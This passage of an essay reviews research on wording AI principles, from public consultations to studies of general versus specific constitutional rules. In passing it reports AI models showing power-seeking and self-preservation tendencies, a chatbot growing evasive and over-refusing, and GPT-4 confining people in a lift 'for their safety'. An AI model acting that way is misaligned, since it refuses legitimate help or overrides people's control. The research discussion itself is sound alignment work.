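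None of this isolates the effect of wording, because the two constitutions differ in subject matter, length and style. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether a model followed its principles. They trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic calls a likely mistake because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. Training a third model on the public's original statements would have shown whether merging and rewriting them mattered.

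Huang and colleagues recognise that participants may agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest giving people templates, categories or specific questions, and showing them examples of a model's behaviour. They also found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. Their first point weakens this conclusion, because we would also expect little polarisation if most statements were too general to divide anyone.

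### Chain of Alignment: the public sets goals and experts write rules

A different response is to accept that the public will agree on general aims and have someone else work out the details. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) tested this on chatbot conversations about mental health. It criticises Collective Constitutional AI for principles such as the one about "the most good qualities", because whoever applies that principle decides what is good instead of the public.

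Konya and colleagues also argue against asking the public to vote on detailed rules. Suppose Alice wants a chatbot to keep a user in a health crisis alive. If she votes on how it should reply, her vote also reflects her guess about which reply would work, and she has no medical training. Two people with the same goal may vote differently because they predict different results. Konya and colleagues therefore separate objectives, which describe what should happen, from rules, which describe what the chatbot should do.

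They divided the conversations into general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations, and followed these steps for each:

1. About 300 members of the public discussed the subject online and suggested good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 combined the suggestions with broad support into draft objectives.
2. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts in a workshop.
3. About 300 people voted on the revised objectives. The researchers kept those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group they examined.
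4. The experts developed rules for achieving the objectives, starting from drafts by GPT-4 and from suggestions of their own.
5. Several experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective.

Each set of objectives had between 96% and 98% support, and even the least supportive demographic group reached at least 92%. An earlier process that asked the public about a mental-health policy for chatbots had reached 76%. Konya and colleagues think the improvement may come from separating objectives from policies, since "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies". The arithmetic of contested details also predicts higher support, because hardly anyone will vote against an objective such as "The user avoids impulsive actions".

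The experts wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation, usually with a sample reply. The table paraphrases four published pairs. The last column is an illustrative reading of what the public vote left open.

| Public objective | Experts' rule | What the public didn't decide |
|---|---|---|
| The user avoids impulsive actions. | Avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling the user to break up with a partner. | Whether the chatbot should speak up if the partner is violent |
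| The user doesn't get a clinically inaccurate idea of mental health. | Never say that a recommendation "will" improve a symptom. | How much hope to offer someone who needs encouragement |
| The user acts to make the situation less urgent. | Give enough detail for the user to follow a recommendation immediately. | Which recommendations a chatbot may make without a clinician |
| The chatbot shows compassion. | Always acknowledge the user's distress immediately. | Whether this applies to someone who only wants information |

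The rules become much more concrete. Two judges could easily agree on whether a reply says that an exercise "will" help, but not on whether it leaves a user with an inaccurate idea of mental health. The sample replies probably help too, because having to write a compassionate sentence makes it harder to leave "compassion" vague. Some filler remains, such as "if indicated" and "try to", and Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the rules rigorously for vagueness.

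To test the rules, GPT-4o scored 65 chatbot responses on how well they followed the rules, and mental health experts separately rated how well the same responses served the objectives. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4o's scores also separated responses that served the objectives from those that worked against them, with an AUC of 0.964, so a response from the first group would outscore one from the second about 96% of the time.

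These figures show that the rules captured the experts' understanding of the objectives. No member of the public rated the responses, so the public might have judged them differently. Whether the rules reflect what the public wanted therefore depends on whether the experts read the objectives as voters did.

### What the public loses when experts write the details

The case for leaving the rules to experts is strongest when a rule depends on a fact. A vote wouldn't settle whether acknowledging distress calms people down, which is a question for research. Konya and colleagues also found signs that liking a rule is a poor guide to its usefulness. Before evaluating each rule, the experts said whether they personally supported it, and this support had a weak negative correlation (-0.17 on average) with how well the rule predicted good responses. With so few rules and only 65 responses, that could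 be chance, but it gives little reason to think a vote would pick the best rules.

The separation works less well when objectives conflict. For non-urgent conversations, the public wanted users to feel validated and hopeful, and to have an accurate picture of mental health. Telling users that "results can vary" is more accurate but gives them less hope. How much hope to give up for accuracy is a question of values, and the experts decided it when they wrote the rule. The public had ranked the objectives by importance, but the formula that combined the rules gave every objective equal weight.

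In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that AI systems with power over people need legitimacy, and that a company can't supply it by writing good principles on the public's behalf, because citizens have to take part in drafting them. His argument suggests that near-unanimous support for Chain of Alignment's objectives doesn't by itself give the rules public authority, even if the experts chose well. People could accept every objective and still object to the rule about personal decisions.

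A public vote on vague principles doesn't solve Abiri's problem either. In Collective Constitutional AI, a grader model determined what "least scary" required, and nobody could read that interpretation in advance. The experts' rules are at least written down, so people can see what they object to. An organiser could keep most of the benefit by putting some of the rules to a public vote, especially those that experts disagree on or that favour one objective over another. Voters could see each rule with its sample reply and a short explanation of why the experts chose it.

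### Asking people about particular conversations

OpenAI tried asking the public about cases before writing any rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants saw prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good answer, and they could add criteria of their own. OpenAI wanted to compare their preferences with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

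For comparison, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI admits that the result depends on how the ranking model interprets general wording. For example, several different rankings could follow from the Model Spec's statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum.

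Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some of them after internal review. Participants never saw the final proposals. This process asks the public about examples and lets OpenAI infer the rules, whereas Chain of Alignment asks about aims and lets experts infer the rules. Ranking replies reveals preferences that a vote for "objectivity" would hide. But the same ranking can support several rules, and nobody asked participants which one they meant.

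Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria from this study in *CoVal*. After removing unclear, contradictory or irrelevant ones, they had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Each criterion belongs to one prompt, so it doesn't need to state a condition or name a context. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and academic studies. That is much easier to check than "Choose the response that is as truthful as possible".

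The researchers also made a shorter list for each prompt, with up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. Language models did much of the merging and rewriting, with human review. Some detail was lost, as in Collective Constitutional AI. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should assess the effect on gender equality, including possible benefits and harms for women. In the short version, the model only has to mention how polygyny affects gender equality. Other details were preserved in shorter form. A criterion about basic income that keeps people from starving but leaves them a reason to work became a request to discuss "subsistence-level" designs and incentives.

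Concreteness had drawbacks here too. The short lists together contain nearly 4,000 criteria, none of which covers a prompt outside the collection. Participants also didn't see the criteria that others had written, so only the writer of each one rated it. The group therefore never voted on the most personal details in the collection.

In a follow-up with 982 participants and 140 of the prompts, Hitzig and colleagues tested whether people preferred responses that satisfied more criteria. The full lists correctly predicted the crowd's preference between two responses 75% of the time and the short lists 76%, compared with 50% for chance, so the extra detail in the full lists didn't improve the predictions. That may be because all the responses to a prompt were versions of one original answer, and few may have differed on the points the short lists omitted. A more direct test would compare responses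 that differ only in such a detail, such as two answers about polygyny where only one covers both its benefits and its harms for women.

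## General and specific principles in model training

In the CoVal follow-up, detailed lists of criteria predicted people's choices no better than short ones. Concreteness may therefore matter more when people vote on a principle than when a developer uses it. Voters need definite wording to know what they are agreeing to, but a capable model might work out what a general principle requires.

### How a principle shapes a model

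*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same basic method as Collective Constitutional AI. Language models write questions and pairs of answers, and a grader model judges each pair against a written principle. Developers use many thousands of these judgements to train a preference model, which can score any answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The chatbot does not need to read the principle. The wording affects it only through the grader's choices, so a more concrete wording makes no difference unless it changes some of those choices.

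### One general idea against twenty narrow principles

Kundu and colleagues studied whether a model could learn good behaviour from the single idea of doing what is best for humanity. For comparison, they wrote four principles for each of five tendencies that could become dangerous in a more capable system: expressing a desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, seeking risk, and insisting on its own identity. One of these principles is to choose the response that shows "less of a desire for power and control". They worded the general idea nine ways, one of which is to choose the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run".

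In the cleanest comparison, the grader judged the same pairs of answers to nearly 99,000 questions, once with the narrow principles and once with the general ones. The researchers then tested the resulting preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions. One question is whether the assistant would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals. A good preference model scores "no" higher than "yes".

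The general principle performed nearly as well as the narrow ones on several tendencies. It did worst on identity, where it selected the safer answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that identity is only weakly connected to what is good for humanity. That is plausible, since the phrase doesn't specify whether an AI should claim to be the same individual after a restart. Some of the narrow principles on identity were also unclear. Under one of them, the grader picks the response that best fits the views of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who wrote about personal identity, so the grader has to know what those views were.

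"Specific" in this study mostly means narrower in subject. A principle about showing less desire for power gives a direction but no threshold, so it would score about 1 on the 0 to 3 specificity scale, while the general wordings would score 0. The study therefore provides little evidence about rules as definite as "give no calorie target".

On more familiar kinds of harm, the general principle did better than the narrow ones. The test used 500 pairs of responses where four crowdworkers had all agreed which was less harmful. A version of the general preference model trained on a wider range of questions even beat a model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

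The researchers also trained chatbots on the general principle. When the training included human judgements of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the chatbot as helpful as one trained with principles about toxic, illegal and unethical content, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less interest in power and survival. Without the helpfulness data, the chatbot became evasive during training and began many replies with "I am not designed to".

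Both versions also stopped giving opinions. When asked whether they would say that their country should welcome immigrants, they replied that an AI system shouldn't take or couldn't offer a position on such subjects. Some people who would vote for an AI that is good for humanity would welcome this neutrality and others would object to it, but they couldn't have predicted it from the principle's wording.

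Kundu and colleagues conclude that one general principle can partly replace a long list of specific ones, while detailed principles give finer control over particular harms. The general principle worked well in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but much less well in one with 52 billion. Current models are far more capable than those of 2023, so they can probably use general principles at least as well.

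### Matching people's choices and following a principle

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared many more principles, but with a much smaller model. They collected 185 from Anthropic's constitution, the good-for-humanity list, the public's statements in Collective Constitutional AI, and research on values and online discussion. They put each into the form "Choose the response that ..." and labelled it positive if it describes what a response should contain, or negative if it describes what a response should avoid. They also labelled each as describing either a trait, which is a lasting quality such as being reliable, or a behaviour, which is a particular action such as giving advice.

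The researchers ran two tests. In the first, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, applied each principle to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two responses. On average, it picked the same response as those people 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, the researchers trained a version of the model on Anthropic's 58 principles and had it answer 300 new questions. Llama-3-8B then judged, one principle at a time, whether these answers were better than the starting model's.

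| | Matching people's choices | Following the principle after training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Positive principles did better, with 27% higher odds of a match. | Eight of the ten best-followed principles were negative, and eight of the ten worst were positive. |
| Trait or behaviour | Behaviours did slightly better. Traits had 5% lower odds of a match. | Eight of the ten best were traits. The ten worst were evenly divided. |
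| Caution about medical advice | 51.3% of choices matched, one of the lowest results. | The trained model won 62% of comparisons, the second-best result. |
| Putting humanity first | No separate figure | The trained model won 25% of comparisons, the second-worst result. |

The differences in the first test are smaller than they sound. If negative principles match people's choices 55% of the time, 27% higher odds means positive ones match about 61% of the time. The people in these datasets also never saw the principles, so the test can't show which wording they would have voted for. It only shows which principles led a small model to the choices people made.

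Some principles with almost no content did very well. "Choose the response that provides the better answer" matched people's choices 68.5% of the time in the conversations about helpfulness. It gave the model no guidance, so the model must have applied its own standard for a better answer, which was often close to people's. An organiser who selected principles by this measure could easily end up with platitudes.

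### Why the results differ

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that trained models do best with clear, action-based rules because they can't adapt abstract principles to context as humans can. Their own labels for the principles only partly support this. Most of the best-followed principles were negative, but they described traits, such as not being aggressive. The worst-followed principle was also negative, but it described behaviour.

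A simpler explanation is that the tests reward different things. A principle about medical advice doesn't help a grader choose between two responses about cooking, so the grader's choices across a varied set of conversations will be close to random. A broad principle such as "be helpful" applies to nearly all of them. The first test therefore puts narrow principles at a disadvantage, however well they work on their own subject.

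Negative principles had the advantage in the second test because the training conversations and the 300 questions all came from a dataset about avoiding harm. A model that learns to refuse more often will also give less medical advice and sound less aggressive, because a refusal leaves out nearly everything a negative principle forbids. But refusals do badly on a principle about being friendly or benefiting humanity. The pattern might partly reverse if researchers trained and tested the model on requests for everyday help.

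The researchers also compared different principles rather than two wordings of the same one. Negative principles in their collection are often about caution, and positive ones about rights or kindness, so the effects of wording and subject are hard to separate. To isolate the wording, they could train one model to choose the most reliable response and another to choose the least unreliable one.

A long list of narrow principles also leaves few relevant training examples for each one. With 58 principles and 11,230 training conversations, random selection gives each principle about 190 conversations, many of which will have nothing to do with it. A model trained on just 15 of the principles followed all 58 about as well as a model trained on the full list. It also resisted 68% of attempts to trick it into unsafe answers, compared with 58% for the full-list model and 45% before training.

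Even so, the model trained on 58 principles won only 45.5% of the comparisons across all of them, so its answers were slightly worse by those principles than before training. Part of the reason may be that the judge, Llama-3-8B, is poor at recognising which of two answers is better for humanity. Kundu and colleagues found that general principles needed a very large model.

### Whether different models read a rule the same way

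A rule that leaves little room for interpretation should lead different readers to the same verdict. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, using 56 rules adapted from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They rewrote each instruction for comparing two responses as a requirement for a single response, beginning "Your response must". Five open models then judged whether real chatbot replies complied.

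For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half the replies, and for two of those rules this happened on more than 85% of replies. One of the two was about equality and fair treatment. The other required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which closely resembles the general principle that had worked well in Anthropic's experiments. Graders can therefore disagree widely about what such a principle requires in a particular case, even if training on it makes a chatbot safer overall.

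To find out whether better wording helps, He and colleagues had one model judge each reply under 12 different reading strategies, modelled on those that American judges use. A narrow reading keeps to the words of the rule, for example, while a broad one considers its purpose. If *p* is the share of readings under which a reply complies, then:

**Disagreement = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)**

The score is 0 if all 12 readings agree, 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly. The researchers trained another model to rewrite the five rules with the most disagreement. Most of the model's reward was for reducing disagreement, and the rest was for keeping the text close to the original. The table shows average disagreement over 5,000 replies, with the rules shortened.

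| Original: a response must ... | Rewritten: a response must ... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
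| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small edits almost eliminated disagreement without making the rules much more concrete. The last rule still doesn't identify a risk or an action. Disagreement probably fell because most everyday replies have nothing to do with the rule. A pancake recipe doesn't discourage torture, so a strict reader could say it breaks the original rule, while a relaxed reader could say it complies. Neither could say it promotes torture, so both would agree that it complies with the rewritten rule.

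The rewriting also weakened the torture rule from "oppose" to "not condone". A chatbot that gives a neutral account of a dictator's methods would break the original rule but not the new one. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that the torture rule changed, although their discussion mixes up the original and the new version. The reward for staying close to the original may not have helped much, because it counted changed characters, and changing a few characters can change what a rule requires.

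Agreement within one model was also a poor guide to agreement between models. The rule about equality was the most consistent when a single model read it in 12 ways, but it was one of the two rules that most divided the five models. The researchers rewrote the rules using verdicts from only one model, so other models might still have disagreed about the new versions.

The same single-model test offers some support for concrete rules. Narrow prohibitions on threats, insults and medical advice caused very little disagreement, with maximum scores of about 0.04, while a rule about minimising existential risks reached 0.54. But the rule against medical advice may cause little disagreement partly because most conversations aren't about medicine. A fair test would use only replies that come close to breaking the rule.

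### Detailed rules in hard cases

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) focused on such difficult cases. They generated over 300,000 requests that pit one value against another, such as a request for a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut costs by half, with no caveats. They gave the requests to twelve models, and more than 70,000 produced substantially different responses across most of them.

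The researchers then had three models judge whether answers by OpenAI's models complied with the company's Model Spec, which is far more detailed than any list of public principles. On average, pairs of judges agreed on 72% of the 5,000 answers. They would have agreed on about 52% by chance, and Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.42. The requests were chosen to cause trouble, so agreement on ordinary conversations is probably higher.

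Many disagreements arose because the wording left a question unanswered. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge accepted the course because everything in it was true, but another rejected it because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. A rule to "be accurate" would have to specify whether omissions count as inaccuracies.

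The document also wasn't detailed enough to distinguish good answers from merely acceptable ones. When a user in danger asked how to make a weapon from household items, all of OpenAI's models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges considered every answer compliant.

Adding detail resolves a conflict between two rules only if it specifies which rule takes priority. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping breached a safety rule and refusing breached the instruction to assume that users have good intentions. All five OpenAI models failed the compliance check on 9.7% of requests in a sample where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. When every available answer breaks some rule, the fault may lie in the document that sets the rules. Such conflicts are a particular danger for principles from a Polis consultation, because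 people vote on each statement separately and never decide which should take priority.

### What a concrete principle would have to achieve

These tests suggest a stricter standard than filling a template or scoring 2 on the specificity scale. Judges from different companies should reach the same verdict on cases near the rule's boundary, and some of those cases should fail.

The models' shared verdict should also match what voters meant, which neither study measured. He and colleagues state that consistent judgements don't guarantee the rulemaker's intent. An organiser could check by showing 20 borderline replies to a sample of the people who voted for a principle and asking which ones break it. Suppose the models all allow a reply that gives a 15-year-old a calorie target, while 80% of the voters would forbid it. The models would then be applying the wording consistently but not as most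 voters meant it, and rewriting it to make the models agree more closely would not help.

If the voters split evenly over that reply, they had no shared intention for better wording to recover. The organiser would have found a disagreement that the original vote concealed, and could hold another vote on that case. This test resembles the engineers' practice of asking for testable requirements, with voters supplying the correct answers.

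### The case for general wording

General wording, like the moral graph's values, can cover situations that nobody foresaw. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a trained model to a judge facing a new case. When statutes and earlier decisions support several answers, the judge has to turn to considerations such as justice or policy. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that lawmakers don't know which facts will arise and haven't fully settled what they want.

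A fixed rule can also give the wrong answer in a case it clearly covers. For example, a rule might bar an assistant from giving a calorie target when a user under 18 asks for a weight-loss diet. If a 16-year-old says she plans to eat 500 calories a day, the most useful thing to tell her might be roughly how much her body needs, which the rule forbids. An exception could fix this, but someone would have to think of it first. A principle about protecting young people's health would let the assistant tell her.

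Kundu and colleagues think long lists of specific rules may become less effective as models grow more sophisticated. Their results partly support this, because the general principle carried over to harms it didn't mention.

One objection to a general principle is that its meaning depends on how the grader interprets it, as with "least scary". Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem" with their own approach. People who voted for "good for humanity" have no say in the grader's interpretation, which will depend on culture, language and period, and presumably reflects its training text in some complicated way.

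He et al. told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. When told of a deadly virus and a lockdown outside, it locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good. Both decisions followed from a plausible reading of "harm", but few people who approved the laws would have expected the first one.

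Models also differ in how they fill the gaps. The five models in He and colleagues' study generally leaned towards broad readings, but how strongly varied by model and rule. In Zhang and colleagues' difficult cases, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini models emotional depth, and models from OpenAI and xAI efficiency. Two companies could therefore train on the same public constitution and produce chatbots that both follow its wording but have different priorities.

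Judges also interpret vague laws, but they publish reasons, follow earlier decisions and can be overruled on appeal. A grader that only outputs a probability for each of two answers gives no reasons that the public could challenge. He and colleagues also point out that legislatures leave records of what lawmakers intended, while the training process they examined has no such record. A consultation could provide part of such a record by publishing participants' reasons and the cases they had in mind, and giving both to the grader along with the principle.

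The objection is weaker where nearly everyone would fill the gap in the same way. Kundu and colleagues' general principle did well on pairs where four crowdworkers agreed, so the grader's background knowledge was close to common opinion there. But the researchers had excluded pairs on which people disagreed, where voters would most want to control the interpretation. Since organisers have limited time to write detailed rules, they have a reason to focus on contested cases, even though votes tend to remove contested details.

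### The form of developers' documents

Developers have moved away from lists of short principles. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list that ranged from opposing torture to avoiding medical advice. In January 2026, the company replaced it with a long prose document that explains its values and reasons, relies mainly on the model's judgement, and keeps a few absolute prohibitions.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec that Zhang and colleagues tested combines broad principles with specific rules, exceptions and worked examples. For instance, it tells the model to assume an objective point of view, but it also has a section on regulated advice and an exception that lets the model transform sensitive text the user supplies.

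The examples show how a principle applies and aren't meant to cover every case, but they need interpretation too. In one example, the model is supposed to write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. Zhang and colleagues argue that OpenAI's models contradicted this example when they refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good. A reader could reasonably reply that a plan to sell a harmful product differs from an essay making a false medical claim.

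In documents like these, a short public statement would be only a starting point. "The AI should protect young people's health" could be the broad principle. The document could then add a rule against calorie targets, an exception for a girl who plans to eat 500 calories a day, and a sample reply to show the difference. Participants in a consultation usually vote on something like the broad principle, and the company writes the rest.
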